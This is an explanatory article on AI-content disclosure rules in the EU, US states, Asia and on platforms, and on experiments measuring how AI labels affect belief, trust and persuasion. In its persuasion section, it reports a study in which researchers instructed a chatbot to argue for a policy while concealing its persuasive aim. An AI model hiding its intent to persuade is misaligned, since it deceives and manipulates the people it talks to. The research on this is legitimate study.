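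Advertising copy and product descriptions are normally outside the rule, but the Commission says this exclusion doesn't cover claims about subjects like health, consumer safety or sustainability. The clothing brand's AI-drafted line that a shirt is machine washable is exempt. If the same software adds that the cotton uses half as much water, the description may need a label. Supplement sellers are more likely to need labels than furniture shops because their descriptions often make health claims.

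Most careful publishers can avoid the label through an exception for human review. The exception requires both that a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The review has to concern the substance of the text. In the Commission's view, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spell-check, a glance before publication, a written editorial policy that nobody applies and a check by a second AI system are not enough. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on its merits. The exception no longer applies if the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off. The Commission also expects publishers to publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible, for instance on the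 website or in a printed colophon.

The clothing brand can therefore leave the water claim unlabelled if its merchandising staff check the claim against evidence, rather than just correcting the punctuation, and the brand takes responsibility for publishing it.

The exception suits readers who care whether somebody checked the text, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote it. A fully AI-written essay needs no label once an editor has checked it and taken responsibility. Readers also can't tell whether the review took place, because an unlabeled article looks the same whether a newspaper checked it properly or a website published it unchecked.

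Under the exception, careful checking relieves a publisher of the duty to label its text but not its images. A newspaper that generates a realistic image of a real event must label it even after checking every detail with witnesses. One can defend this difference because readers know that someone composed an article, while many still take a realistic picture as a record of the event.

### What the Code of Practice adds

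Article 50 doesn't prescribe wording or a symbol for disclosure. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, gives more detailed guidance, with one part for providers and another for deployers. Deployers who sign commit to a common kind of label, with rules for its design and placement, and to an internal process for deciding what needs one. In the code, "will" marks measures that authorities will monitor, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones.

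The code is explicit that a label's purpose, as Bontcheva and colleagues put it, is to tell people about the content's artificial origin rather than its trustworthiness. Viewers may not draw that distinction. Someone who sees an AI label on an accurate storm warning could reasonably doubt the warning.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and authorities will focus on whether a signatory follows it. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures work. The guidelines suggest that it compare them with the code's measures one by one, and warn that it may face more requests for information. Authorities may also treat following the code as a reason to reduce a fine, but the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

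By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Bulgari, Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the advertising group Dentsu, several offices of the agency McCann and several Greek news sites. About half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, young companies. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have not signed the deployers' part, although they become deployers whenever they use AI for their own advertising.

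### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a furniture chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a shop with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The European Commission says that authorities should consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and whether it was negligent or deliberate. Intent can therefore affect the size of the fine, though it doesn't affect whether the content is a deep fake.

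National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. Among deployers, the EU's AI Office oversees only companies that use a system they built on their own general-purpose model. National authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Their powers took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

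There is little public information about enforcement. The European Commission's web page hosting its guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was current to 5 November and mentions no fine or decision, though it isn't a register of cases. The first decisions will matter most on points where the Commission interprets the law most broadly, such as whether an invented person counts as an "existing" one, because a company that appeals a fine could bring the question before the Court of Justice.

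## Other laws and platform rules, and what triggers each

The furniture retailer might add a generated woman to the sofa in its generated living room. In the EU, disclosure would depend on whether viewers will take her for a real person. In New York, it would depend largely on whether the retailer intends them to, and the rule there covers only generated people. In China, the retailer would have had to declare the picture even without her, because the rules there cover anything the software generates.

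### New York's rule on generated people

The New York law amends an older advertising statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation intended to give the impression of a performance by "a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Using one in an advertisement triggers disclosure, and no one has to prove that viewers were deceived or would have made a different purchase. The words "intended to create the impression" exclude cartoons and other figures not meant to pass as human.

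The definition also covers figures made with "a software algorithm", so a lifelike person made with conventional CGI could count. But it covers only a "performance", and a woman sitting motionless in a still picture may or may not be giving one, so labeling her is safer.

The duty falls on a business that deals in the property or service advertised, produces or creates the advertisement, and has *actual knowledge* that a synthetic performer appears in it. If the retailer licenses a stock photograph and the supplier never mentions that software generated the woman, the retailer isn't liable, even if a careful look at her hands would have shown this. The FTC's rule on fake testimonials is stricter because it also covers a business that should have known. A weakness of New York's law is that an advertiser that never asks its suppliers about AI is better protected than one that does. It is also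 unclear whether the knowledge of an agency that generated the woman counts as the retailer's own.

The law doesn't apply to audio advertisements, or to advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words into another language. A film studio needn't disclose a synthetic performer in a trailer if the film uses the performer in the same way. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and billboard owners are not liable for advertisements they merely carry.

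Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 11 December 2025, with the disclosure duty starting on 9 June 2026. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the statute doesn't define a violation, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out. If the retailer runs 200 versions of its advertisement, it owes $996,000 if each version is a violation, but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one. The statute also doesn't specify who enforces it, though Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to take the role.

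According to the law firm MSK, the bill's sponsors wrote that unlabelled synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative". This reason fits the law poorly, because the law doesn't cover news and a generated woman on a sofa, for example, doesn't contribute to a news narrative.

### California's rule for the makers of AI tools

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make generative AI systems, not to advertisers who only use them. These companies must mark the images, video and audio their systems generate, whether or not the content could mislead anyone.

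The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). When it took effect, the act covered publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* sets out the duties. Where technically feasible, providers must put a hidden mark in each file that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made a file. The act exempts services that offer only games, television, films or interactive experiences that users didn't make.

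The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach costs $150,000. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue.

SB 1000, which amends the act, became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), and TechInformed reported in August that it would take effect at once if enacted. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the final votes, the bill removes the million-user threshold and the duty to offer a visible label. If the final text kept both changes, the act now covers small providers and no longer requires anything the audience can see. A California Assembly analysis also lists routine edits such as cropping, sharpening, colour changes and background noise removal, apparently to keep them from counting as AI alteration.

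Duties that start on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms, and in 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices, may affect advertisers indirectly. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks. If that ban covers anyone who handles a file, an agency could break the law by removing the watermark from an AI-generated picture before delivering it to the retailer, even though neither company had to label the picture.

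### China, South Korea, India and Vietnam

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also depend on the technology used, but they bind more parties. The service that generates a file must put a label in the file's metadata, and must add a visible or audible label to kinds of output that could confuse the public, such as synthetic voices and generated faces. A platform then checks the metadata of uploads. It labels a file as AI-generated if the metadata shows this, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI.

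Users have to declare generated content when they post it, so the retailer would have to declare the sofa picture even without the woman. A provider may give a customer a copy without the visible label on request, as long as the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to tell users in advance that they use generative AI and to indicate that the output is AI-generated. The notice must be clearer when sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality, but it can be more discreet in artistic works. The general duty depends on the technology used, while the duty to give a clearer notice depends on something closer to whether the content could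 deceive people. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

The Korean act regulates the companies that provide AI, so a shop that uses an image generator for its advertising has no duty to label the result. The government announced in December 2025 that it would require labels on AI-made advertisements, after a run of them featuring fake doctors and other invented experts. The bill was still pending in August 2026.

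India's test is much closer to the EU's. Its amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover audio and visual content that appears real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The retailer's picture of the sofa alone shows no person or event, but adding the woman could bring it within the rules. The rules exclude good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't materially change the content.

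Indian law puts the duty to disclose on online services. Services that let people create AI-generated content must label it, and large social networks must ask users to declare it, check the declarations and display a label. A service that doesn't comply risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post, a far greater threat to a large platform than a fixed fine. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover a tenth of the image.

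Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides duties between providers and deployers as the EU does. Deployers must tell the public when generated or edited content could cause confusion about whether people or events are real. The law allows a less intrusive notice for films and works of art, and leaves the details to a government decree.

### The federal position in the United States

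No federal law requires advertisers in general to label AI-generated content, though companies that sell labelling or compliance software often wrongly tell customers that the FTC requires it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, applies the same way to generated and filmed advertisements, so it doesn't require a label if the picture misleads nobody about anything that matters.

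The mistake may come from a loose reading of real FTC rules. The agency's rule on reviews forbids invented customers and doesn't let advertisers label them instead. Under its endorsement guides, influencers should disclose that a brand is paying them, which is separate from whether they exist.

President Trump tried to limit state AI regulation with Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, on the same day that New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this review was due by 11 March and that the department was to pass the laws it identified to an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice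 Department. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can displace, and New York's took effect on schedule.

The Justice Department's best-known challenge concerned discrimination, not labels. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law that required developers and deployers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the department joined the suit on 24 April. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination. That argument doesn't obviously apply to a notice that a woman in an advertisement is computer-generated. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that by July Colorado had "already repealed" the regulations, though the FTC that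 month described the act as "recently revised".

The Justice Department set up another AI group in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The group is more likely to pursue someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice than an advertiser who forgets to label AI content.

The executive order also told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to AI systems' truthful output conflict with federal law. The FTC had 90 days, according to Moriarty (2026) in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, but published its proposal well after that, on 1 July 2026. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company might be deceiving consumers if it steers its system's answers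 away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. The proposal doesn't address labels on images or advertisements.

Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company could avoid deception by telling users the truth about its model's aims, if the notice is prominent enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The FTC also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require conduct it considers deceptive. On that theory, a law like New York's would probably not be overridden, because it requires advertisers to tell viewers something true.

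The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposed disclaimers would make this worse. It also argues that the FTC can't displace state laws that Congress has left alone. The objection about state laws seems strong, because a policy statement only describes how an agency interprets a statute. The FTC took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have issued a final version.

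### How far a state can compel a label

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to compelled speech, a test few laws pass. The state must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient toward required commercial disclosures because of *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. In that case, the Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs.

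Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A short line reading "this advertisement contains a computer-generated person" seems factual enough and imposes little burden, but a label large enough to crowd out the advertisement would be vulnerable to challenge.

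The dispute is over whether preventing deception is the only state interest that can justify a required disclosure. Several appeals courts accept others, such as public health. The federal appeals court that covers New York blocked Vermont's milk labels in *Amestoy*, but it later limited that decision to cases in which the state's only interest is consumer curiosity. New York can argue that its law keeps viewers from mistaking generated people for real ones, which is probably enough. A state that required a label on every AI-retouched sofa picture would have a harder time, because consumer curiosity would be almost its only justification.

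Courts have been hostile to AI disclosure laws that reach beyond commerce. In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required a label on satire. Christopher Kohls sued over the law after making a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice. The label had to be as large as the biggest other text in the video, and Kohls showed that a label that size would fill the screen in his. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The judge rejected the label requirement because it applied to political speech and would have spoiled the parody.

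The same judge permanently blocked a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. That law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The law firm Cahill (2026), which represents the challengers, reported in March that California's appeal was pending.

California has done better in court with a law about commerce. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they trained their models on. xAI sued to block it, and on 4 March 2026 the judge refused. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge found that the law made companies speak directly to the public, which would normally bring strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial. The judge held that the speech was commercial, even though it didn't look like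 advertising, because it gives the public information it needs "to determine whether they will use" a model, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge still acknowledged that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

xAI appealed, and its argument matters to anyone drafting a label law. It wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent consumer deception in advertising, or else to speech that proposes a commercial transaction, as LawAI explains in a discussion of the appeal. Labels on advertisements would survive the second version, because an advertisement proposes a transaction. Under the first, a state could require a label where an AI image misleads buyers, but would have to defend a label on every AI image under a much stricter test. Supporters of California reply in an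 amicus brief in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) that commercial speech has never been limited to proposing a sale. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

That month, the same appeals court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

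The Supreme Court may settle part of the question. According to Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for business interests, the Court asked the federal government in June for its views on *PhRMA v. O'Day*, a drug industry challenge to a state reporting law. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) describes the issue as whether a reporting requirement passes intermediate scrutiny merely because it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product. Nearly every AI label corrects such an asymmetry, since the seller knows how the picture was made and the buyer doesn't. If the Court takes the case and rejects that justification, label requirements justified only by the buyer's lack of information will be hard to defend.

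### The rules of platforms

YouTube and Meta are private companies, so these constitutional limits don't apply to them and they can set their own disclosure rules. Most of those rules require disclosure only for realistic content.

| Platform | What the uploader must disclose | What needs no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic video that makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened | AI-written scripts, beauty filters, colour changes, plainly unrealistic scenes |
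| Meta, ordinary posts | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Cartoons and other unrealistic styles |
| Meta, political and social issue advertisements | Realistic content showing invented people or events, or real people doing what they didn't do | Cropping, sharpening and colour correction, unless they matter to the claim |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | Unrealistic styles such as cartoons |
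| Google Ads, election advertisements | Synthetic content that inauthentically shows real or realistic-looking people or events | Resizing, red-eye removal, background edits that don't create a realistic event |

The trigger in each row is close to a test for risk of deception, because it depends on whether viewers could mistake the content for a record of something real. The platforms' triggers don't depend on whether the mistake would matter. YouTube comes closest to considering this when it decides where to put the label, which is normally in the description but appears on the video itself for subjects such as health, elections and finance.

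The penalties are contractual. YouTube can add a label itself or remove the video, and it can suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they repeatedly fail to disclose. Google and Meta can reject a political advertisement, and Meta can penalise an advertiser who keeps failing to disclose. TikTok removes some content even if it is labelled, including AI likenesses of children and of private adults who haven't consented.

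Platforms also apply labels without asking the uploader. Meta labels advertisements made with its own generative tools, and TikTok reads C2PA metadata to find AI content made elsewhere. The use of AI triggers these labels, so a retailer can receive one on an accurate picture of a sofa that no platform rule required it to disclose. The wording of Google's new "AI Disclosure" label also refers to the use of AI.

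### Bookshops, games and journals

Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish a book. Amazon treats content as AI-generated if a tool created it, even if the author then edited it heavily. If the author writes the text and uses AI to brainstorm, correct or polish it, Amazon calls the work "AI-assisted" and doesn't require disclosure. The rule doesn't depend on what readers believe about the work, and Amazon doesn't show authors' disclosures on the book's page.

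Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has asked developers since January 2024 to describe any AI-generated art, sound, writing or code in their games. It shows much of the answer on the game's store page. If AI generates content during play, developers must also explain what stops it from producing illegal material. In January 2026 Valve revised the form to clarify that it covers content players see or hear, including marketing material, and not AI tools that only make developers' work more efficient.

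Valve's revision is sensible. Players who dislike generated art can use the notice to avoid games that contain it. Few players would choose a game by whether a programmer used AI to find a bug, and if that counted, almost every studio would have to disclose AI use.

Scholarly journals ask for more, because readers rely on authors to take responsibility for every sentence. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects authors to say at submission whether and how they used AI tools. It doesn't allow chatbots to be listed as authors, since software can't take responsibility for the work. The publisher Springer Nature doesn't require authors to disclose AI copy-editing of human-written text, such as corrections to grammar and style, but it generally doesn't allow AI-generated images.

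A journal can enforce its disclosure rule by retracting a paper. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* did this in 2023, after a reader noticed the words "Regenerate response" in the middle of an article. The authors had copied the label of a ChatGPT button along with its answer. They told the publisher that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the paper, and the publisher retracted it because they hadn't declared this when they submitted it.

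## How AI labels change belief, trust and persuasion

An AI label gives people one fact about how the content was made, and they infer the rest. Researchers measure these inferences with experiments similar to copy tests, in which randomly chosen groups see the same headline, article or picture with or without a label.

The method isolates the label's effect well, but it has limits that apply to most of the experiments below. Participants usually come from paid online survey panels, whose members may be younger or more used to AI than the public. They see the label once, often in a survey that asks directly whether something is true, a question few people ask themselves while scrolling. They report a judgment but don't have to act on it.

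### Perceived accuracy

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with a total of 4,976 people. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news headlines in late summer 2023. Half the headlines were true and half false, and ChatGPT had rewritten half of each kind. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all of ChatGPT's headlines, on half of them, or on half of them and half of the human-written ones. Another group saw the false headlines marked as false. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, on six-point scales.

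Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points, about as much for true stories as for false ones. Most of the drop came from accuracy ratings, which fell by 0.21 points, while the fall in sharing was too small to distinguish from chance. Without labels, people had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage. Ratings of human-written headlines fell by a similar amount when they were wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", since marking false headlines as false lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the AI label.

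In the second experiment, in March 2024, about 3,000 people in the US and the UK rated ten headlines, and some of them first read a definition of "AI-generated". Under the mildest definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style. Under a middle definition, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. Under the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

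The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points among people who read no definition and by 0.08 among those who read the strongest one. It had no detectable effect among those who read either of the two weaker definitions. People left to interpret the label therefore reacted much as if AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked them what such a label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. This *full-automation inference* is often wrong, since large news organisations mostly use AI under closer supervision.

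If a reporter writes a story and uses AI to tidy the sentences, readers who see no label aren't misled about anything important. Once the newspaper labels the story "AI-generated", some will think that nobody reported it. In advertising law terms, the label is then a half-truth, because AI was involved but readers are misled about how. Google's label for advertisements "created or edited with AI" could similarly mislead shoppers about the supplement company that puts its real bottles in generated kitchens, if they assume the bottles are generated too. However, Altay and Gilardi didn't test advertisements, and Google's wording at least mentions editing.

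A British study has a much better sample, drawn from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 panel members read an article in mid-2024 about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) that was laid out like a BBC News page. For a random half, the article ended with an AI icon and the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

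The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by a little less. Support for the policy and concern about misinformation in online news didn't change. The study covered one article on one topic, and readers may have been reacting partly to the name ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues also had a random half of the sample read a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. They expected this to increase the label's penalty, but their estimates imply a penalty of roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Some of the penalty in 2024 may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. If so, the penalty has probably shrunk since, unless the growing dislike of AI that Gallup found among young adults has replaced unfamiliarity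 as a cause.

### Trust in people who disclose

A reader can accept that a text is accurate and still trust its author less for using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of trust, with tasks ranging from routine communication to art. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure of AI use, and investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.

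Trust fell even among people who used AI often. It also fell when Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked its output. Altay and Gilardi's mild definitions did remove the penalty, but they asked whether a headline was true, and proofreading doesn't make it less true. Schilke and Reimann asked about the person, who may seem to have cut a corner. Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attributes the loss to a sense that the discloser has departed from how people normally do such work, and so seems less committed and less authentic.

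Trust may have fallen partly because AI use is material. Students reasonably expect a professor to read their essays, and a professor who uses AI without saying so leaves that expectation in place. But Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, notes that disclosure lowered trust in these experiments whether or not participants already suspected AI use. Those who already suspected it had less of a false belief to correct, so some of the fall must be a reaction to the admission.

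Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example with a detector. A designer who expects clients to find out therefore has a reason to tell them first, even though disclosure will also lose some trust.

The effect of disclosure on trust also depends on the kind of writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes an experiment in which 261 people judged a fictitious author across six kinds of writing, before and after learning that AI had written the text. After learning this, they found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially in emotional and personal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some even approved. A customer might well resent an AI-written condolence letter from her insurer more than AI-written washing instructions.

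Undisclosed AI help also gives readers false beliefs about the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each writer's input, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people rated both sets of paragraphs without knowing which was which.

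On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and their political opinions 4.5 points more extreme. Readers also took the writers to be better educated and richer. Another 8,798 readers trusted writers more, and found them more persuasive, when the AI had done more to distort how those writers came across.

Readers who don't know about the AI are therefore mistaken about something that affects how much they trust the writer. An AI label would only partly correct this. Readers would learn that the polish may not be the writer's own, but not how confident or educated the writer is. If the penalty that Schilke and Reimann found applies here, they might even trust the writer less than if they had read the unaided paragraph.

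### Persuasion

Early studies of labels and persuasion had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them, especially compared with arguments credited to a human expert. In another experiment, which used messages tailored to the reader's personality, this effect was minimal.

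*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans in July 2024, before and after each read one of four messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The messages argued for policies that few people had firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A third of the participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, a third were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

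Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

The comparison with no label is weak evidence about materiality, because many people who saw no label had no false belief about the author. Only 39% of them thought a person had written the message, while 31% thought it was AI and the rest were unsure. Comparing the two labelled groups is more useful, since most people in each believed what the researchers had told them about the author. Those who thought it was AI moved 1.04 points less than those who thought it was a human expert (the interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Believing the author was AI therefore reduced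 the message's effect by at most about three of the ten points, and perhaps not at all. The exception was older participants, who moved about 3 points less when they thought the author was AI.

These messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh regardless of who compiled them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that AI text with a more personal style might suffer a larger penalty. That seems right for testimonials, whose force depends on a real person being behind them. Describing the model as "expert" may also have weakened the label's effect.

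AI is harder to overlook in a conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, exchanged at least two rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, and gave the opinion again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its intent to persuade.

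One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner during the chat. A third saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
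| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set a threshold in advance and tested whether the label's effect fell inside it, rather than relying only on the lack of a significant difference. They could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it alone remembered it afterwards.

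The disclosure probably had no effect because almost no one held a false belief for it to correct. In every group, including the one with no disclosure, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group with no disclosure also remembered seeing an AI label.

Participants had not fully grasped the chatbot's purpose. Those who read its instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, thought of more counterarguments, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. In the terms of deception law, the hidden aim was material to their opinions, as the hidden seller is material in an advertisement disguised as news.

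The experiment can't show which part of the longer disclosure caused its effect. Learning that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its aim might put people off more than the aim itself. The researchers also picked issues on which a similar chatbot had already proved persuasive, and people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. The result also doesn't carry over to a realistic picture in a social media feed, where viewers often don't know that AI was involved.

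### Effects on unlabelled content

Labels can also change what people think of the unlabelled items beside them. Researchers first noticed this with fact-check warnings. Pennycook and colleagues found that when a platform flags some false headlines but misses others, people find the unflagged false ones more believable and are more willing to share them. They called this the *implied-truth effect*, because readers seem to assume that an item without a warning has passed a check. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) report in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

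AI labels should have a weaker effect of this kind. Viewers could reasonably infer from a missing fact-check warning that somebody checked the claim, but they can infer at most from a missing AI label that a camera took the picture. They would treat that as a sign of truth only if they also mistook "AI-generated" for a hint that the claim is false.

Some viewers do seem to make it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had real photographs and half had realistic AI images, and each half included both true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, the researchers put a third of the labels on the wrong images. Participants said whether they believed each claim. The table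 compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Fewer people believed it |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed it |
| Real photograph | False | More people believed it |
| Real photograph | True | No clear change |

Only the top row shows the change lawmakers hope for, and that change was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

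Wrong labels also misled people. Participants who saw some errors followed the labels on AI images much as those who saw only correct labels did, so they were more likely to believe a false claim when the platform had failed to label its AI image. The labels didn't make people feel safe. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 67% thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled, although the question may have suggested this to them. Three quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

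The instructions may have exaggerated these effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify posts with false claims, which makes a label look like a clue. Altay and Gilardi looked for the same spillover in both of their experiments and found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that images and text work differently. So far, the evidence that AI labels make unlabelled falsehoods more credible comes mainly from one experiment. The IAB could be right that unlabelled content may gain undeserved credit, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

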